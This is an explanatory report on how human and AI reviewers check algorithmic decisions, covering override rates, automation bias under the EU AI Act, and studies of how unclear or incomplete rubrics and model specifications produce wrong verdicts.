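However, in its description, SSA explains what the program is for but not how many errors it prevents. Comparing officials who use it with those who don't would be misleading, because careful officials may be more likely to use it. The agency could get a better estimate by switching off a few types of alert for a random half of officials and counting the corresponding errors in both groups.

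That experiment should also count errors that no alert covers, because officials might assume that a draft without alerts is sound, as Lyell and colleagues' medical students seemed to.

SSA also uses "heat maps" that, according to Curda, show whether a mistake is common to all of its judges or peculiar to one. This distinction matters for a written standard because if a single caseworker keeps counting insurance payouts as income, she needs training, but if everyone does, the checklist is probably unclear. Since 2011, SSA's judges have also been able to look up why their own decisions were sent back and take training on that point.

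### What an override rate can and can't show

Agencies that use algorithms often have only one figure on human review, the share of recommendations that officials override. Spanish police officers who use VioGén overrode 5% of its recommendations.

The override rate depends on three other rates. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then the override rate is

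R = e·H + (1 − e)·F

Very different values of e, H and F can produce the same R. The table shows three hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 recommendations and override 50.

| | Wrong recommendations | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 30 | 90% | 2.4% | 27 | 23 | 3 |
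| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 15% | 2.5% | 30 | 20 | 170 |
| Poor system, overrides at random | 200 | 5% | 5% | 10 | 40 | 190 |

An auditor who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these offices apart, but having someone independently re-examine 100 randomly chosen approvals from each office would make the difference obvious. The first office's sample would probably contain no errors, while the other two would contain about 18 and 20. The person who re-examines the approvals should work without the reviewers' checklist.

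The Board's accuracy rate was in effect an override rate, since 94% accuracy meant that the attorneys objected to 6% of drafts. The figure became less reassuring when researchers compared the attorneys' verdicts with those of a court that used a different standard.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because officials who override 30% of recommendations could be catching a bad system's errors or replacing good recommendations with their own prejudices.

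Officials may also let a recommendation stand even when they notice it is wrong. EDPS suggests that some fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, while others feel unqualified to challenge it. Written criteria could give officials grounds to override, but only if their office accepts those grounds. Such criteria would have done little to protect the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

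In other cases, the people with the relevant expertise have no power to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and a better rubric for judging grades wouldn't have given it that power.

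The override rate would be more informative if officials had to record which criterion each override relied on. If caseworkers overrode 50 refusals and cited one-off payments in 40 of them, the office would know what to ask the supplier to fix. The office would also need to check the decisions caseworkers approved, because a caseworker who never opens the bank records won't record any reasons to analyse.

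EDPS also describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the algorithm. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". EDPS recommends that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The benefits office would then first measure how many wrong refusals the AI system produces without a caseworker, and then how many of those refusals caseworkers stop.

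## Studies of the standards themselves: ambiguity, omissions and disputed authority

A caseworker can open every record, follow the checklist carefully and still approve a wrong refusal if the checklist is unclear or leaves out the point that matters. Some researchers have therefore tested the standards rather than the reviewers. They mostly use AI models to apply the standards, since a model can apply the same text to thousands of cases at little cost.

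### Can AI judges stand in for human readers?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people on 2,458 checks. In each check, the judge decided whether an AI-generated research report or the log of an AI's coding task satisfied one rubric item. The score averages the share of satisfied items and the share of unsatisfied items that the judge identified correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best AI judge scored 94.7% on research reports and people scored 94.5%. On coding logs, the figures were 89.4% and 90.5%. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers derived the correct labels from the human answers.

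The best AI judges therefore apply clear items about as well as people do. The items were clear partly because the researchers had removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source.

When several capable AI judges disagree about a rule, it's reasonable to suspect the wording. Tests with AI judges are a good way to find passages that allow two readings, but they are weak evidence of how often those passages would mislead a human reviewer. People and AI models can get similar overall scores and still make mistakes on different items. A caseworker knows what the eligibility rules are for and can ask a colleague, but may also skip a page when tired, which an AI model doesn't do.

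### Three judges and one specification

Some AI companies publish a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's specification in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated over 400,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling their company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

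Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025) then received the whole specification and decided whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. The three pairs of judges agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% of the responses. Chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42. These figures imply that the judges split two to one on roughly 42% of the responses. They would presumably agree more often on ordinary requests, which rarely involve a conflict between two values.

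In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare their children for college. The model supplied a detailed outline that omitted both subjects and mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. The o3 judge passed the response, reasoning that the request was permissible and the outline contained no false science. Claude failed the response because the specification calls for factual accuracy and the outline deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

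Both readings are defensible. The specification requires accuracy but doesn't make clear whether a true but deliberately incomplete answer counts as accurate. One more sentence could settle that. A benefits office would face the same question if every statement in a refusal letter were true but the letter left out an exception that would have helped the family.

Claude flagged 48% of the responses and o3 flagged 36%. The agreement figures imply that o3 flagged, and Claude passed, about 10% of all responses. That share would be close to zero if Claude were simply stricter. For example, when a user asked how a bank decides on loans, the model explained a simplified formula for educational purposes. Claude passed the answer, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. An office has to resolve differences like these by deciding what the rule means, because telling reviewers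 to be more or less strict won't fix them.

Zhang and colleagues inspected the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. They considered the disputed points subjective for people too, but had no human raters to confirm this.

A specification can also contradict itself. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid causing harm. If a request has both a dangerous use and a legitimate research use, helping may break the safety rules and refusing may break the rule about good intentions. All five of the OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues take such failures as a sign of problems in the text, since five different answers should include an acceptable one, though in some of these scenarios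 all five models may just have behaved badly. Still, a reviewer whose standard contains two conflicting principles can defend either verdict by quoting one of them.

In other cases the specification was not detailed enough to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response because the specification did not distinguish a helpful refusal from a bare one.

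### How wording produces wrong verdicts

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges can also agree on a verdict that makes little sense. In the study, AI judges assessed 16 models against the published rules of three companies. One OpenAI rule says refusals should usually be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. The researchers found this rule easy to evaluate, and in their example all the judges reached the same verdicts.

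Under another OpenAI rule, which covers imminent danger, the model should try to prevent harm, but it should also avoid advice that could injure someone if it is improper, admit its lack of expertise, and offer only generic advice that is common knowledge. Several models responded to an emergency with instructions for CPR, which can keep a person alive until an ambulance arrives. The judges marked all of these responses as non-compliant.

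Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. A human reviewer, knowing what CPR is for, would probably have passed the instructions. But a reviewer whose employer treats the rule as binding might well have failed them too, and with some reason, since badly performed CPR can injure someone. The judges may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule itself is flawed.

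Rules can also change when somebody turns a long document into a checklist. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used software to extract 1,003 obligations from eleven laws, guidelines and company specifications, and restate each as a rule that an AI judge could apply. An expert compared 56 of the restated rules with the original text and judged 53 faithful, but according to the expert's notes, several of those 53 had lost a qualifying clause. One prohibition had lost its exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. A rule about instructions from other AI agents omitted the statement that the model doesn't have to follow them.

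Lost qualifiers can cause both false alarms and missed errors. Rhodes and Singer conclude that they can only inflate the number of violations, because a model that correctly relies on a missing exemption will appear to break the rule. That holds for a prohibition, but not for a rule that authorises something. Suppose the benefits office's rule is "refuse if monthly income, without one-off payments, exceeds the limit", and the checklist shortens it to "income exceeds the limit?" A caseworker who follows the checklist will wrongly approve the refusal of a family whose one-off insurance payout took it over the limit.

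Rhodes and Singer also measured how much the results depend on who applies the rules. They had three AI judges from different companies assess the same 40 responses by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against OpenAI's strictest rules. The judges found violations in 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% of the responses. Yet across all the rules, the three judges ranked seven models in almost the same order. An office could therefore use one standard and one set of reviewers to compare two AI systems, but the error rate they report for either system would not be very reliable.

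### Repairing an unclear standard

Adding definitions and examples is the obvious way to fix an unclear standard. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested this on the preliminary question of whether a rule needs judgement at all. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A computer can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is "material". An office that sorts its rules this way can automate the simple checks and leave its reviewers more time for the rest.

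Rhodes had four AI models label conditions as either "decidable" by a fixed check or a matter of judgement. The models disagreed on 65% of the conditions taken from the EU AI Act and 52% of those from guidance by FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. Rhodes then added a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples to the instructions. The share of disputed conditions fell by 30.9 percentage points for the AI Act and 19.6 points for FINRA, to about a third for both. The share stayed at 33% for the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit.

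Agreement improved much more than accuracy. With the longer instructions, the models agreed unanimously on 71 conditions from the two regulatory sources that they had previously disputed, and they were right about 57.7% of them. A majority vote under the original instructions had been right about 49.3% of the same conditions, but labelling every one "decidable" would have been right about 74.6%. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models called a condition a matter of judgement when a fixed check could have settled it.

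Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were just as correct, and changed nothing else. This time the models were right about 75.9% of the newly unanimous conditions, where "right" only means matching labels that another AI model had assigned. This figure and the earlier one cover partly different conditions, and with so few conditions the difference could also be partly chance. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of examples affects verdicts than that either set is good.

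People may respond differently to examples. Earlier research found that concrete examples made human raters more accurate when the raters lacked relevant knowledge. But if a benefits office illustrates "one-off payments" only with insurance payouts, its caseworkers could easily be unsure whether back pay or a gift counts. The office could test this by giving two groups of caseworkers different examples and comparing their verdicts on cases already settled independently.

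Disagreement can also show which items need repair. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) compared how a human expert and five AI models answered a 21-item checklist for 38 papers. The items were yes-or-no questions about how well a certain type of statistical study reports its methods. After they revised the items that caused the most disagreement, agreement among the six raters (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

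One item was whether a paper reported the size of each group of participants "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models. The AI judges often answered yes when the paper reported the sizes for only some models, but the expert required them for all. The researchers split the item in two, one about the final model and one about every model. They also reworded a vague item about the distribution of the data to name tests that would satisfy it.

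Splitting and rewording probably explain only part of the improvement, because the researchers also dropped some of the most disputed items. One required a paper to include a plot for each model. The expert followed that wording, but the AI judges tended to accept a single plot, and they matched the expert only about 10% of the time. Dropping the item raised agreement, but it also removed a requirement that most papers failed. For the original 38 papers, the researchers also converted the expert's old answers to fit the new items instead of collecting new answers.

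Clarifying or deleting a checklist item can raise kappa, but deleting it lowers the checklist's coverage. An office that revises its checklist should therefore record which errors the deleted items used to catch.

### Errors that a rubric leaves out

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage directly, using three sets of medical questions that come with rubrics for marking an AI's answers. Clinicians wrote the rubrics for the best-known set, HealthBench, which has about 11 criteria per question. The researchers took an AI model's answers and had another model insert a single error into each, without reference to the rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, invented studies and missed warnings. An AI grader then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

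On all three sets, the two answers in a pair most often received identical scores. HealthBench did best, but the original answer still won only 60% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, when chance would give 50%. The original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types.

Rubrics often covered the errors their writers could anticipate, such as recommending the wrong treatment or telling a patient with an urgent condition to wait. They were much worse at covering wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and unsupported extra diagnoses. An answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" even if the dose is a hundred times too high.

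The missed errors could affect patient care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often.

It matters less here than in the studies of ambiguity that the grader was an AI, because a criterion about doses is missing from the rubric no matter who reads it. But these results don't show that human graders would overlook the same errors. The AI grader judged each criterion separately, so it couldn't object to anything else. A doctor might notice a dangerous dose while checking another criterion, and would then need somewhere to record it. In terms of the coverage model, the experiment shows that coverage was low, but it doesn't show that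 the rubric distracts people from unlisted errors.

The researchers then added the error types to the rubric as explicit criteria. On some of the HealthBench questions, the grader now caught 90.6% of invented studies and 86.4% of unnecessary referrals to urgent care, but only 61.8% of wrong treatments. It also raised false alarms, often flagging genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A human reviewer would have a similar problem judging from memory whether a study is real, so this criterion works only if the reviewer can look the study up.

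Even these detection rates are optimistic, since the researchers knew which types of error they had inserted. They also tried a more open-ended method, in which a system searched the web for evidence on each claim in an answer. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the system caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

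Precise criteria also reduced the need for a knowledgeable grader. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, weak and strong AI graders differed a lot with a generic rubric and much less with one that named specific facts. When the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. But the software that wrote the specific rubrics had information about the correct answer, which an office reviewing real decisions wouldn't have.

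### Article 14 and the question of whose standard counts

A standard can be clear and complete and still lack authority. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to recognise and respond to anomalies and to remain aware of automation bias. But an output is an anomaly only relative to what it should have been. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act mentions fairness only five times and doesn't define it in the binding text. The preamble describes it in broad terms such as equal access and the absence of discriminatory effects.

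Reviewers can't simply take their criteria from the law, because much of it doesn't concern individual decisions. In Rhodes and Singer's collection, a panel of AI models found that only 25% of the obligations in financial conduct rules were ones an AI system could meet or break in a single response or action, compared with 68% in AI companies' specifications. These shares are rough, since a human expert disagreed with many of the panel's verdicts, but there is a clear reason for the gap, as regulation mostly places duties on organisations. Someone, perhaps the provider or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), has to translate those duties into criteria for a particular hiring decision or benefit claim.

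Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this makes the provision on automation bias hard to enforce. They reason that providers must do more than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. If reviewers still defer to the machine, that could be evidence that the provider has failed. But one bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. Proving it usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the system's records for signs such as implausibly quick approvals.

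Their deeper objection is that nobody can call a set of decisions biased without knowing what the unbiased decisions would have been. They illustrate this with an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the selection is unfair by the provider's threshold.

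| Whose standard | What the reviewer would compare the selection with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's | A ratio of at least 80% | Unfair, because the ratio is 75% |
| The deployer's | The employer's own view of the candidates and the process | Possibly fair |
| EU non-discrimination law | The context, with less weight on statistics | Depends on the case |

The employer has a reasonable argument. With four men selected, one more woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%, so a single candidate could change the verdict. If the system had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 75%, but chance would be a much less likely explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold wouldn't bind the reviewer in any case. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, so the reviewer should apply non-discrimination law, where judges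 have relied more on context and intuition than on fixed ratios.

A reviewer's approval of the selection might therefore count as automation bias under the provider's standard but as sound judgement under the employer's. The Board of Veterans' Appeals and the court above it had a similar dispute.

The argument is strongest for contested values such as fairness and much weaker where the rules settle the answer. If the eligibility rules exclude one-off payments, a caseworker who approves a refusal based on an insurance payout has clearly made a mistake, and an office can count such mistakes.

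An employer can also detect undue influence from an AI even when people disagree about the right answer. It could show the same application to two random groups of reviewers, telling one that the AI recommends an interview and the other that it recommends rejection. If most people in both groups follow the recommendation they see, the recommendation largely determines the outcome. Such a test could show that a review process is prone to automation bias, but it couldn't prove that bias affected a particular rejected candidate, which a court would usually have to decide.

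Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the duty could make reviewers too ready to reject the AI's output. The Act names overreliance and no other bias, so providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage rejection. The harm from wrongly rejecting good output would fall on the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Providers could comply by lowering the reviewer's threshold for objecting without improving the reviewer's ability to tell good output from bad (d′).

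"Automation Bias in the AI Act" proposes that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Such standards could specify how to test a review process, for instance by giving reviewers a mix of correct decisions and planted errors. But before the test could include a case in which the AI selected three women and four men, someone would still have to decide whether that selection counts as an error.
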